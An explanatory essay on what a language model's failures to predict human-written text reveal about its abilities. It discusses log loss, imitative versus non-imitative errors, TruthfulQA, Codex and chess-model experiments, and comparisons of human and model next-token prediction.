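# What a language model's failures to predict human text show about the limits of its abilities

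## The inference from a failed prediction to a missing ability

A large language model is a computer program that takes the beginning of a text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. Developers train these programs on very large collections of human writing, and most of what the programs can do, from translating to writing code, comes from that training. Because training rewards a model for continuing text the way people do, some people argue that a model that continues a text in a way no person would must lack whatever keeps a human writer from making the same mistake. Some go further and conclude that the model, or any program like it, will always lack it.

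One example of a mistake comes from GPT-3, a model that OpenAI released in 2020. The blogger nostalgebraist (nost (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*) reproduced parts of a GPT-3 text that begins as a near-copy of the Wikipedia article on the sixth Harry Potter film. The facts are right until the plot summary, which starts with a Harry Potter fan's dream that the late headmaster, Albus Dumbledore, is alive and in critical condition at the Ministry of Magic. Harry and his friends set off to rescue him. Snape accidentally breaks his neck in a duel and dies, and Bellatrix kills Dumbledore. Later Harry wakes up and finds Dumbledore in the hospital wing. The article and the plot then stop abruptly, followed by a few lines of film review that recommend the movie for its action and humour, and the text ends with the word "Advertisements".

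According to nost, no one would have written this sample, "not even as satire or surrealism or experimental literature". It has no point as a joke, its plot loses track of who is alive, and it runs three genres together without a break, in a combination that human writers never produce. He grants that people can be weird, but says the sample is alien to its context in a way that deliberate weirdness isn't. He also admits that the sample is exceptional and that he had to dig through plenty of unobjectionable text to find it. A commenter under the post objected that people do talk like this in dreams, or during a stroke or a seizure. That may be a fair point about brains, but GPT-3 learned from written text, and people seldom write in those states.

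### How a model comes to write a text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, each of them a word or a piece of a word. Given the tokens so far, $x_1, \ldots, x_t$, its task is to estimate $P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \ldots, x_t)$, the probability of each possible next token. In an example from *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention (2026)*, a good model gives "sun" a high probability after "The Earth revolves around the" and gives unrelated words much lower ones.

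Training needs a penalty for bad estimates. The usual penalty is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over the text.

$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{t-1})$$

With natural logarithms, the penalty is about 0.1 if the model gave the actual token a probability of 0.9, 0.7 if it gave 0.5, and 6.9 if it gave 0.001. An automatic procedure called gradient descent then slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the penalty, and repeats this over billions of tokens.

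The model gets its probabilities by computing a score for every token in its vocabulary, exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by their total. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs (2026)*, a paper on how networks represent data, splits the resulting loss into two terms. The first falls when the score of the actual next token rises, and the second falls when the scores of all tokens go down. Neither term measures truth, consistency or good sense, so these affect training only to the extent that they help predict human text.

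Developers call this stage pre-training, and a model that has gone through only this stage is a base model. The original GPT-3 was one. The assistants that most people use have also gone through post-training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes this as a stage in which developers reinforce helpful and accurate replies and discourage harmful or inaccurate ones. The inference from a failed prediction to a missing ability is most straightforward for base models, because post-training adds goals besides prediction.

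To generate text from a model by sampling, a user supplies an opening, called the prompt. The program draws a token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats with the longer text. Every token has some probability, even an absurd one, because an exponential is never zero. The log loss is calculated from the probabilities a model gives to text that people wrote, so it does not measure the quality of the Harry Potter sample, which GPT-3 generated. That sample is one random draw from GPT-3's probabilities and not necessarily the most probable text.

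### The argument in steps

Spelled out, the inference runs like this:

1. The predictive objective, the training goal of giving high probability to the token that actually comes next, rewards a model for saying what a human would say here.
2. Saying what a human would say here requires some ability A.
3. If the model could have A, training would have produced A and put it to use here.
4. The model failed to say what a human would say.
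5. So the model lacks A.

In the Harry Potter case, A would be something like keeping track of which characters are dead.

Marks and colleagues give examples that support the second premise. To correctly continue a worked solution to 347 × 28, they argue, a model has to understand the algorithm for multiplying numbers of several digits, and to predict how varied chess games continue, it has to understand the rules of chess. Continuing a short story about a man who gives an ex-colleague a lukewarm reference because he wants the job himself requires modeling what both characters believe and want. "Requires" is a strong word for any single case, since a model might have seen that very sum in training, but the claim is much more plausible for thousands of sums that appear nowhere in the training text.

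The fourth premise looks like the safe one, and for a single sample it isn't quite. A strange token can turn up by bad luck. A regular pattern of strangeness is better evidence, and *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction (2025)* makes the connection exact with the idea of a distinguisher: a function that takes a text and returns 0 or 1. Its advantage is the difference between how often it returns 1 on human text and how often it does so on the model's. In the simplest version, where the function takes in the whole text,

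$$\text{advantage} \le \sqrt{D/2},$$

where $D$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the amount by which the model's total log loss on a human text exceeds, on average, the lowest loss that any predictor could reach. Suppose that one in ten of a model's plot summaries brought back a dead character without explanation, and that human summaries never did. A function that checks for this has an advantage of 0.1, so the model's loss must exceed the minimum by at least 2 × 0.1², or 0.02, per summary. A telltale error therefore does mark a shortfall against the objective. But the shortfall that it guarantees is tiny, spread as it is over the hundreds of tokens in a summary.

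The inference depends mostly on the third premise, and in particular on the word "could", because what a model could do depends on the conditions. GPT-3 had a certain size and design, and was trained on a certain body of text for a certain time. If the premise means "could have A under those conditions", then a failure shows at most that those conditions didn't produce A. People who draw the inference often go on from "the model lacks A" to "the model cannot do better than this". The second claim is an upper bound, a claim that a model can't exceed a stated level under a stated range of conditions. That range is usually wider than the conditions of the original failure, and may include other prompts, tools, further training or a larger network.

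Nost's draft contains a forecast of this wider sort. He wrote that Dumbledore would still die and be reborn in GPT-4's text, though a little less often, and that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not. He made this forecast after reading tens of thousands of samples from models of many sizes. When he published the draft four months later, he added that he no longer fully endorsed all of its claims.

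### The case for the inference

To find out whether a mouse can get through a maze, nost observes, one puts food at the end. Asking GPT-3 a quiz question is a poor equivalent, because training rewarded GPT-3 for predicting how a text continues, not for right answers as such. Human authors are often ignorant or mistaken, so a model can lower its loss by predicting their errors. A wrong answer to a quiz question may therefore be what GPT-3 was trained to produce.

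That excuse doesn't apply to the Harry Potter text. People who summarise films, even carelessly, keep dead characters dead or explain how they came back. A model that tracked the deaths would give less probability to Dumbledore in his hospital bed and more to what human writers do put at that point, which would lower its loss. Pre-training directly rewards this better prediction. It doesn't reward a base model for leaving a useful ability unused, since the model has no rater to please and no competing goal. If GPT-3 had been able to keep track of the deaths, it presumably would have done so.

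The shape of the log loss strengthens this argument. Raising the probability of the actual token from 0.001 to 0.01 lowers the loss by 2.3, as much as raising it from 0.1 to 1. Training pressure is therefore greatest where predictions are worst, and nost argues that models consequently spread their capacity widely and fix their greatest weaknesses first. A large deficiency should not last long if the network has the capacity to fix it. This is probably the best reason to believe the third premise. Its weakness is that the worst predictions by this measure are those that gave almost no probability to what a human actually wrote. A model that puts 1 percent of its probability on absurd continuations adds only about 0.01 to its loss, however bad those continuations seem to a reader.

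In the comments nost defends a closely related idea, his recommendation that researchers test for an ability by training the model further on a task that needs it. One commenter doubted this, since the extra training might fail to bring out an ability that the model does have. Nost replied that the test still has the right structure, because if the model has the ability and doesn't use it, the optimisation procedure is missing an available improvement. The same reasoning applies to pre-training, which is also an optimisation procedure. But nost concedes in the same reply that such tests give only a lower bound on ability. A student who knows the material can fail an exam because of some upset at home, but a student who doesn't know it would need an astronomical coincidence to ace it. Inferring that an ability is missing from a failure is therefore less reliable than inferring that it is present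 from a success.

The claim that a base model has no aim besides prediction is also ambiguous, since it could describe the model's training or its motives. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training to evolution. Evolution optimised the human brain for reproduction, yet a person doing arithmetic isn't thinking about reproduction, and a monk can use that same brain to take a vow of celibacy. On this view, training on prediction shaped what is inside a model without necessarily giving it the goal of predicting. If so, the third premise can't rely on the model's motives and has to rely instead on training being thorough enough that gradient descent would have strengthened any mechanism that lowered the loss, wherever it helped.

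The monk also suggests how that could fail, since mechanisms that worked well in the conditions that shaped them may misfire elsewhere. A few sentences into its plot summary, GPT-3 was continuing its own output instead of a human's. Another commenter, janus, who had run many experiments with GPT-3, blames this process for much of what looks like delusion in the model, because sampling turns a guess into part of the text, which the model must then treat as given and can't go back to change.

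### Competence, performance and three different conclusions

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) applies to machines a distinction that Noam Chomsky introduced in linguistics in 1965. Competence is what a system knows, and performance is what it does when something prompts it to use that knowledge. A native speaker of English who blurts out "I swimmed yesterday" knows how to conjugate the verb, while an English speaker who can't follow a sentence in Mandarin lacks the knowledge. We therefore can't tell from a failure alone whether the knowledge is missing.

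In Firestone's examples, researchers distinguish a missing ability from a hidden one by removing the obstacle that might be hiding it. Babies drop their favourite toys with no apparent concern for gravity, but this may be due to poor motor control rather than ignorance. When psychologists showed infants objects that floated without support, the infants stared for longer, as if surprised. Chimpanzees who grow up near English speakers don't learn to speak, perhaps only because of their vocal tracts, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim to sign. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which strengthened the case that the competence was missing. A failure can therefore be evidence that an ability is missing, and it is stronger evidence once researchers have ruled out other explanations.

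In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, and performance as how closely its behaviour meets that standard in an experiment. They criticise researchers for applying this distinction to language models almost entirely to discount successes. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the opposite mistake of assuming that a failure on a test always shows a missing competence. A model may hold knowledge that its answer doesn't show.

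Whether a model "lacks A" can depend on the definition of ability. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation (2025)* separates accuracy, the chance of a right answer in one attempt, from capability, which is whether a right answer is among the responses the model can give. If the chance in one attempt is $p$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ independent attempts is $1-(1-p)^k$. A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time therefore has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. Under Harding and Sharadin's (2024) stricter definition, reported in *Just aware enough (2026)*, a model has a capability only if it would reliably succeed when it "tries", under appropriate conditions. The 1-percent model does not meet that standard. Nost had watched models get the same fact right, then wrong, then right again so often that he stopped thinking of them as "knowing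 a fact" or "mastering a skill".

It helps to separate three conclusions that someone might draw from a failed prediction. "This output was wrong" is about a single sample, and reading the Harry Potter text is enough to settle it. "This model lacks the ability" is about one trained network over some range of prompts, settings and aids, and no evidence can settle it until someone specifies that range. "Models of this kind cannot have the ability" covers networks that nobody has trained yet, so no collection of GPT-3 samples could establish it without an argument about the design, the data or the objective.

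*Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation (2025)*, a survey of other training methods, offers an argument of this last sort. It attributes models' trouble with long-range planning and structured reasoning to deeper problems in next-token prediction itself. People might cite both this diagnosis and the inference against the same model, but the two fit together badly. The inference assumes that training on prediction would have produced the ability if the network could hold it, so it attributes the failure to the network, while the survey attributes it to the training objective. If the survey is right about a given failure, the third premise is false in that case. Dumbledore's return, for example, would then tell us something about how OpenAI trained GPT-3 but little about what a network like it could learn.

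## What the predictive objective asks for when a model fails

A model gets the lowest log loss by giving each continuation, right or wrong, a probability equal to how often human writers in the same situation would produce it. The first premise, that training rewards a model for saying what a human would say, is loosely worded because those writers don't all say the same thing.

### Seventeen times twenty-four

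Suppose the training text includes many pages of homework with the line "17 × 24 =", and 70 percent of the pupils wrote the right answer, 408. To keep the sums short, let the other 30 percent all write 388, which is what a pupil gets by forgetting to carry the 2 when multiplying 17 by 4. If a model gives 408 a probability of $q$ and gives 388 the rest, its average loss on this line is

$$L(q) = -0.7\ln q - 0.3\ln(1-q).$$

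The slope of this curve is zero where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which means $q = 0.7$, and the loss there is 0.61. A model that assigns 408 a probability of 99 percent has a loss of 1.39, which is worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each answer 50 percent. Its loss is so high because it is 4.6 for every pupil who writes 388.

The same holds for any number of continuations. If $p$ is the true distribution of what people write and $q$ is the model's, then

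$$-\sum_y p(y)\ln q(y) = H(p) + D(p\,\|\,q).$$

The entropy $H(p)$ is the loss that remains for a predictor that knows the true shares exactly. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section, which is zero when $q = p$ and positive otherwise. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) applies this to a model that learns from many experts who answer the same questions. The loss is lowest when the model's distribution is the average of the experts' distributions.

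Sampling from the best predictor of the homework therefore gives 388 three times in ten, although its top answer is right. Always choosing the most probable token would give 408 every time. A setting called temperature adjusts the output between these two behaviours. The program divides the model's scores by the temperature before exponentiating them, so a temperature of 1 leaves the probabilities unchanged and a lower one favours the top answer. At 0.5, the probability of 408 rises from 70 to about 84 percent, and near zero it is practically 100. The same network can get this line wrong often or never, depending on the temperature the user chooses.

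Even the top answer can be wrong, because the probabilities depend on everything earlier in the text. Suppose that 60 percent of the pupils are careful and get nine sums in ten right, while the other 40 percent are careless and get only four in ten right. Together they still average 70 percent. If a page opens with three wrong answers, the odds are more than a hundred to one that a careless pupil wrote it, so the best predictor gives 408 a probability of only 40 percent, and its top answer becomes 388. If the page opens with three right answers, it gives 408 a probability of about 87 percent.

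Real base models probably make fewer mistakes than this ideal would. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models reproduce many false beliefs and faulty solution methods typical of humans, but usually less often than humans do. It describes models as struggling to "unknow" things when they play someone less educated. A model that gets 17 × 24 right more often than the people it is predicting is also failing its objective, but that failure doesn't show that it can't multiply.

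### Three kinds of failure

What a model's failure shows about its abilities depends on what human writers would have written in the same place.

- An **imitative error** is a wrong answer that the human author of such a text would probably have given. The careless pupil's 388 is one. The objective rewards the model for it, so it is no evidence that the model can't multiply.
- A **non-imitative error** is a wrong answer that no plausible human author would have given. The objective penalises it, so it is direct evidence that the model lacks some ability that human writers have.
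- **Text that no human could predict** is a different matter, because here the model misses what the author wrote and any human reader would have missed it too. A page of lottery results is an example. The loss is high, but the model lacks nothing that people have.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) gives an example of a non-imitative error in which GPT-3 answered 1241 × 123 with 14812. The right answer is 152,643. People make mistakes in long multiplication, but an answer ten times too small would be unusual in human text, and Lin and colleagues attribute the error to GPT-3 not having learned its training text well enough. It is less clear exactly what GPT-3 lacked. A person who writes down such a product has usually worked it out on paper or with a calculator, while GPT-3 had to answer with a limited amount of computation per token.

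A single output often can't be sorted in this way, because the rate of an error matters as well as its content. If 30 percent of pupils write 388 and a model writes it 60 percent of the time in the same contexts, the model makes the error twice as often as the pupils do, and the objective penalises the excess. Sorting a failure properly requires knowing what people write in that context and how often.

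### Falsehoods, bugs and bad chess

Lin and colleagues built TruthfulQA to collect imitative errors. It has 817 questions that some people would answer falsely, on health, law, conspiracy theories and 35 other subjects. They tested their first questions on the largest GPT-3 and removed those it consistently got right, which left 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. They ran the full set on several sizes of GPT-3, GPT-2, a similar family called GPT-Neo/J, and UnifiedQA, a model with extra training in answering questions. The models always chose their most probable token, and the three researchers judged the answers themselves. They counted "No comment" as truthful because it asserts nothing false.

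The best of these models, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58 percent of the questions. A person with internet access answered 250 of the questions and was truthful on 94 percent of them. Larger models were generally less truthful than smaller ones, and the largest GPT-Neo/J was 17 percent less truthful than a model a sixtieth of its size. One question was what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest GPT-3's answer was that a mirror is a piece of glass that reflects light, and the largest GPT-3's answer was that you get seven years of bad luck.

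Lin and colleagues think GPT-3's scores fell as it grew because larger models are better at learning what people write, and people who write about broken mirrors presumably mention the superstition more often than the glass. If so, the lower scores don't mean that larger versions of GPT-3 knew less about mirrors. But the researchers had picked many questions because GPT-3 got them wrong, and it might have got them wrong for some other reason, such as odd wording.

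To test whether odd wording caused the downward trend, Lin and colleagues changed one to three words in each question, keeping its form but making it a plain question of trivia or common sense. On these control questions, truthfulness rose with size in every model family, and the largest GPT-3 and GPT-Neo/J models scored high. Rephrasing the original questions made little difference. GPT-Neo/J also showed the same downward trend as GPT-3, though the questions hadn't been chosen for their effect on it. Odd wording is therefore not the main cause, but Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't as easily rule out weaknesses related to meaning. Their scoring probably also accounts for part of the trend, because small models often gave true but uninformative answers. Only 21 percent of the best model's answers were both true and informative, compared with 87 percent of a person's.

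In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) ran a test in which they controlled how incompetent the human author appeared to be. Their model, Codex, was a GPT model that OpenAI had trained further to predict public code. They took 158 short programming problems with automatic tests and wrote a solution with a subtle bug for 30 of them. One of these solutions is meant to list the planets between two given planets. It works if the first planet is the one nearer the Sun, but returns nothing if the order is reversed. The researchers then gave Codex each problem after three correct examples, after three buggy ones, or with no examples.

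Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Adding a comment that asked for correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little. Codex also did worse with no examples than with correct ones. Because correct examples improved its code, Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex could write better code than it did without them. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples hurt much by being unfamiliar, because the code Codex learned from is full of such bugs.

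*Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs* (2023) describes a related experiment that makes it harder to rule out confusion as an explanation. Four models had to finish a half-written function. They succeeded on the first try in 41.1 to 54.9 percent of cases when the beginning was sound, and in 0.5 to 3.1 percent when it contained a potential bug. With no beginning at all they succeeded in 3.9 to 9.3 percent, so a buggy start was worse than none. The paper suggests that the models may ignore small changes in code or fall back on common patterns, and that they had seldom seen code that works around a bug. Failing to notice the bug would be a real shortcoming, whereas continuing in the style of a poor programmer is what training rewards. The pass rates alone can't show whether the models were confused or imitating. The growing gap in the Codex test does favour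 imitation, since one would expect a more capable model to be harder to confuse.

The clearest case comes from a chess model whose internal activity Karvonen (2024) examined in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*. He trained a small model to predict the next character in the records of 16 million human games, without giving it the rules of chess. He then trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect specific properties from the network's internal activity. One set of probes identified what stood on each square of the board with 99.6 percent accuracy. Another distinguished players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5 percent accuracy, compared with 69.3 percent for a probe on a network with random weights. Estimating a player's skill helps a model predict moves, because weak players make different moves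 from strong ones.

From the normal starting position, the model scored 69.6 percent against the weakest level of the chess program Stockfish, counting a draw as half a win. After 20 random opening moves, it scored 16.7 percent. Karvonen raised the second score to 43.2 percent, without further training, by adding a "skill vector" to the network's internal activity while it played. This vector was the network's average activity on 2,000 games by strong players minus its average on 2,000 games by weak players. The low score after random openings therefore doesn't by itself show that the model had memorised openings and couldn't handle an unfamiliar board.

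Karvonen suggests that the model may play worse after 20 random moves because the game looks like one between bad players, so it predicts bad moves. Consistent with this, his probe classified 99.4 percent of 4,000 such games as low-skill. But the skill vector reversed only about half of the drop in performance. Some of those positions may already have been lost, and many will have been unlike anything in the training games. It is therefore uncertain how much of the drop came from imitating bad players, but a good deal of it was not due to a lack of chess ability.

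### Better than the people it learned from

If a model errs because its sources err, it might seem that it could never do better than its sources. Zhang and colleagues prove this for plain sampling in a simplified setting. They assume $k$ experts who all answer the same questions and count equally, unlimited training text, and a model that reaches the lowest possible loss. The model's distribution $\bar f$ is then the average of the experts' distributions, so its expected score $R$ is the average of theirs:

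$$R(\bar f) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} R(f_i) \le \max_i R(f_i).$$

An average cannot exceed the highest number in it. At a temperature near zero, however, the model stops sampling from this average and picks the answer with the most total support, which amounts to a majority vote. In the homework example, each pupil may be right only 70 percent of the time, but a vote of the whole school gives the correct answer, 408, every time.

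To test this, Zhang and colleagues trained three chess models on human games, with players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. At a temperature of 0.001, the first two models played at a rating of around 1500, well above any player they had learned from. The third did not surpass the players it learned from. The researchers argue that a player rated 1000 plays something like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders. Different people blunder in different ways, so the vote cancels their mistakes, and there is less to cancel among better players. Consistent with this, players' moves in common positions varied less in the datasets with higher rating limits. Most of the benefit also came from a small number of positions, presumably those where a blunder does the most damage.

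In a follow-up, *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used facts about invented people and places, so that the model couldn't have seen them before. They trained GPT-2 on text from 100 simulated experts, who each had 20 percent of the facts right and random errors for the rest. The model completed over 80 percent of the facts correctly at temperature zero, but stayed close to the experts' 20 percent at temperature 1.

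This works only if the experts make different mistakes, and Abreu and colleagues point out that real people often share their misconceptions. Nearly everyone who gets the mirror question wrong gives the same wrong answer. TruthfulQA's models also ran at temperature zero, and for them the majority answer was the superstition. But Abreu and colleagues note that if people write mostly about what they know, as lawyers do when they comment on law, most of the text on a subject can be right even though most people are wrong about it.

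Mistakes in human text therefore don't set a general upper bound on what a model can learn from it. Zhang and colleagues are careful not to overclaim, though. Their models removed errors from human play, but the experiment offers no evidence that the models found solutions a human expert couldn't have found.

### Text that no human could predict

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of advanced AI, argued in a 2023 post, *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, that predicting text can require more ability than writing it. He imagines a web page that lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its two factors. A person can write the line "10403, 101, 103" by picking two primes and multiplying them, but a model has to factor the product to predict the rest of the line. That is easy for 10403, but nobody has a practical method for products of hundreds of digits. If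 the primes came first, the model would only have to multiply them to predict the product, so the same fact can be easy or practically impossible to predict depending on the order in which it is written.

His second example uses hashes. A hash function turns a text into a short string of characters. Anyone can compute the string from the text, but recovering the text from the string is practically impossible. A page that lists hashes followed by the original texts is therefore easy to produce, but no one can predict it. More ordinary writing can also be hard to predict, such as a scientific paper reporting results that surprised the scientists or a news story about an event that no one foresaw.

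These cases affect the second premise, that a correct continuation requires some ability A. The inference depends on the assumption that human writers have A. For the list of primes, A is the ability to factor large numbers, which the person who wrote the list didn't have either. A model that fails on the list lacks this ability, but that doesn't make it worse than a person.

Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to mistakes, arguing that GPT models learn to predict human errors rather than to make them. Someone who knows you well enough to predict your errors could also play you on stage, including your errors, without being as error-prone as you are. Karvonen's chess model is a small example, since part of its bad play seems to have come from estimating how badly others play.

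Actual models can be bad at playing characters who know less than they do. *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models* (2026) describes a test in which 11 models played characters in scenes that included speech in a language the character didn't know. The models could translate the hidden information at least 85 percent of the time. When the scene description only listed the languages the character spoke, the models' use of the hidden information came to 66.7 percentage points on the paper's net measure. Stating outright that the character didn't speak the language lowered this by 32.7 points, but only three models fell below 20. Most of the models nevertheless correctly answered direct questions about what the character could understand.

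When a model writes a character who acts on a sentence she can't have understood, the error is non-imitative, because a competent novelist wouldn't make it. Even this kind of error shows only that the model lacks some ability, not which one. Here the model lacks the ability to keep what it knows separate from what the character knows, but a reader who saw only the finished scene might easily have blamed poor language skills.

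The most disputed part of Yudkowsky's post is its conclusion. He calls it "naked mathematical truth" that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human, and adds that it would be surprising if they ended up thinking as humans do. One commenter objected that, whatever the merits of the broader argument, the two can't be compared directly, because predicting text is a task with no upper limit on performance, while being a human is a level of performance. Humans also have open-ended tasks, such as predicting what their eyes will see next. Doing that well enough to function as a typical person is easier than predicting the internet almost perfectly, but only because the second standard is so much higher. A reviewer similarly complained that Yudkowsky argues for a modest claim and then states a bold one.

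According to the reviewer, Yudkowsky answered in the comments with the modest claim that being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. A defender read the disputed sentence in much the same way, as saying that the task is harder than matching human performance at it, and was told in a reply that this was the intended reading. The defender added that the same is true of practically all tasks, including chess, though many people get this wrong.

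The objection to the comparison seems right. We can infer little about how well a particular network will do a task from how hard the task is at its limit, and we can't conclude that the network must think in an unhuman way. But the objective does keep rewarding better prediction after a model has reached human ability, a more modest claim that the commenter who objected also accepts. A model can therefore fall far short of the best possible prediction and still predict as well as a person, or better. Researchers have measured how well people guess the next token, and the next section covers those measurements.

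### Facts outside the text

A model with unlimited computing power could work out the factors of 10403 from the text, but in many other cases the text doesn't determine what comes next. If a diary contains the words "my locker code is" and the owner chose four digits at random, no predictor, however capable, can get its average loss on the code below $\ln 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. That minimum is the entropy, $H(p)$ in the formula above.

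Everyday language has milder versions of this problem. *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora* (2026) sets out a model of communication in which the situation affects both what speakers mean and which words they use, and speakers leave unsaid what the situation already makes clear. The paper is about recovering a speaker's meaning, but the same difficulty affects predicting the next word. When a customer says "I'll take the" and then points at a blue scarf, the sentence could end in several ways, but someone in the shop is much more likely to guess the ending than someone with only a transcript.

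One experiment separates missing information from missing skill. *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you* (2026) examines which words people stress when they read a text aloud. For 143 recorded utterances, there was also a recording of a second person reading the same words. Predictions from models given only the text agreed about equally well with both readers, while predictions from models given the recording matched the recorded reader more closely. The sample is small, but it supports the paper's interpretation that the text models predict roughly the emphasis that speakers share, and that text alone doesn't allow a closer prediction of any one speaker. A text model that fails to predict one reader's emphasis may therefore have learned everything about emphasis that can be learned from the words.

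Giving a model missing information sometimes improves its predictions. *Before You Say It* (2026) tested predictions of what people would say in everyday conversations, with another model scoring how well the predictions fitted. The average score was 0.463 without any record of a person's earlier conversations, 0.502 with all of those conversations in the prompt, and 0.597 with patterns that the system had extracted from them. So part of the initial shortfall came from missing information about the person. But the patterns came from conversations that were already in the prompt in the second condition, so the model could have made better use of them, and missing information wasn't the whole problem.

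Giving a model more information about a person can also improve its predictions surprisingly little. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) compared models' predictions of survey answers with the answers people gave. According to its subtitle, fuller descriptions of the respondent fail to make the predictions accurate for individuals. Across 133 questions, the model's errors tended to be larger where people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.709. A predictor that gave every respondent the average answer would produce roughly the same pattern. The descriptions may have left out the facts that determine how someone answers, or the model may have made poor use of the descriptions, and the correlation is consistent with either explanation.

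A model that lacks information can reasonably give low probability to what a person actually wrote, but the missing information doesn't justify every continuation the model might produce instead. A model without the locker code should still predict four digits, so continuing with the name of a fruit is a different sort of mistake from getting the digits wrong. Dumbledore's return in GPT-3's film summary is also this sort of mistake, because no likely fact about the imaginary author would explain it.

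## How closely models predict what people say

Researchers have compared models' predictions with what people say in several ways. Some measure log loss, which depends on how much probability a model gives to each token of a text that a person wrote. Psychologists often use a cloze test, in which many people see the same unfinished sentence and give the next word. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give it. Other researchers compare how models and people behave in a whole situation, such as a gambling game, an opinion survey or a conversation. A model can match people well on one of these measures and poorly on another, and a change that improves the match on one can worsen it on another.

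### Guessing the next token

Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, found that people are worse than even small language models at predicting the next token (usually a word or part of a word) in an online guessing game. The sixty players were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab and members of a Facebook group, and were paid $30 an hour. Each player worked through a random stretch of web text, guessing the single most likely next token and seeing the right answer before guessing again. A player's top-1 accuracy is the share of guesses that were right.

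The players averaged 29 percent correct over 18,530 guesses. GPT-3 got 56 percent on the same text, and a GPT-Neo model about 1,400 times smaller than GPT-3 scored higher than every player. Practice didn't help much. The seven people who guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took about five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. Shlegeris and colleagues also cite an earlier comparison by Goldstein and colleagues, in which the combined guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were right 28 percent of the time and GPT-2's were right 36 percent.

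Some of the gap may come from the game itself, because players who hadn't studied how the models' vocabulary splits words into pieces could guess the right word and still miss the token. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, about 62 percent of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because the split words had confused people or because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do.

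Top-1 accuracy also ignores most of what log loss measures, since log loss depends on the probability the model gave the actual token, even when that token wasn't its top guess. Log loss is usually summarized as perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss. A predictor with a perplexity of 12 does as well as one that always narrows the next token down to 12 equally likely candidates.

Calculating a model's perplexity is easy. People can't write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so Shlegeris and colleagues ran a separate experiment to estimate theirs from ratios. They showed 54 participants the beginning of a text and two candidate tokens, one from the original and one that GPT-2 had generated. The participants rated how likely the first was to be the right one, choosing from 11 values between 1 and 99 percent. If $h(x)$ is the probability a person gives to token $x$, and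 $y$ is the token that came next, then

$$h(y) = \frac{1}{\sum_x h(x)/h(y)}.$$

Suppose there were only three possible tokens, and a person thought the true one twice as likely as each of the others. The ratios of each token's probability to the true token's would be 1, 0.5 and 0.5. These add up to 2, so the person's probability for the true token would be one half. With a real vocabulary, the sum has about 50,000 terms, so the researchers estimated it from a small number of alternatives sampled from GPT-2 for each text. They gave a ratio more weight if GPT-2 was unlikely to produce that token.

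The estimate for people was worse than those for the models, which were calculated in the same way. The researchers don't put much trust in the exact figure. The method treats all people as sharing one set of probabilities, covers only 120 points in the texts, and tends to make any predictor look better than it is because there are so few alternatives at each point. Other problems make the human players look worse than they are. Some found the scoring hard to understand, and people are bad at stating probabilities. Someone who is right nine times in ten but always claims to be 99 percent sure has an average log loss of 0.47, while an equally accurate person who claims 90 percent has an average of 0.33.

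Shlegeris and colleagues conclude only that human perplexity is probably high. They reject a figure of 12 that had circulated as evidence that people predict text better than GPT-3, whose perplexity was 20.5. The figure of 12 came from a different study, which asked people to rate how human some sentences looked and then extended a curve far beyond its data. Shlegeris and colleagues think some people might beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best are very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

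### Good prediction and bad writing

So GPT-3 was already better than people at the task it was trained on when it wrote the Harry Potter summary. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that to write coherently, a person needs to find one reasonable continuation, whereas a predictor has to give suitable probabilities to all of them. A predictor can therefore improve by learning details such as rare names and quirks of style that no reader would notice when judging whether a text makes sense.

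A model can predict text well and still write it badly. If a model put 1 percent of its probability on absurd continuations at every token, its loss would rise by only about 0.01, but nearly all the 500-token texts it wrote would contain something absurd, because the chance of avoiding it is $0.99^{500}$, or less than 1 percent. Differences in loss between real models can be much larger. Shlegeris and colleagues measured perplexities of 17.8 for a GPT-Neo model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) and 12.5 for the related GPT-J with 6 billion, a difference of 0.36 in log loss. A model can easily offset an increase of 0.01 by knowing more names and phrases than any person does.

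If a model predicts the average token of human-written text better than people do, it also gives whole texts a higher probability than people do, because the log probability of a text is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Comparing whole texts instead of tokens therefore doesn't change who predicts better. It is a reasonable way to judge who writes better, since coherence belongs to the whole text.

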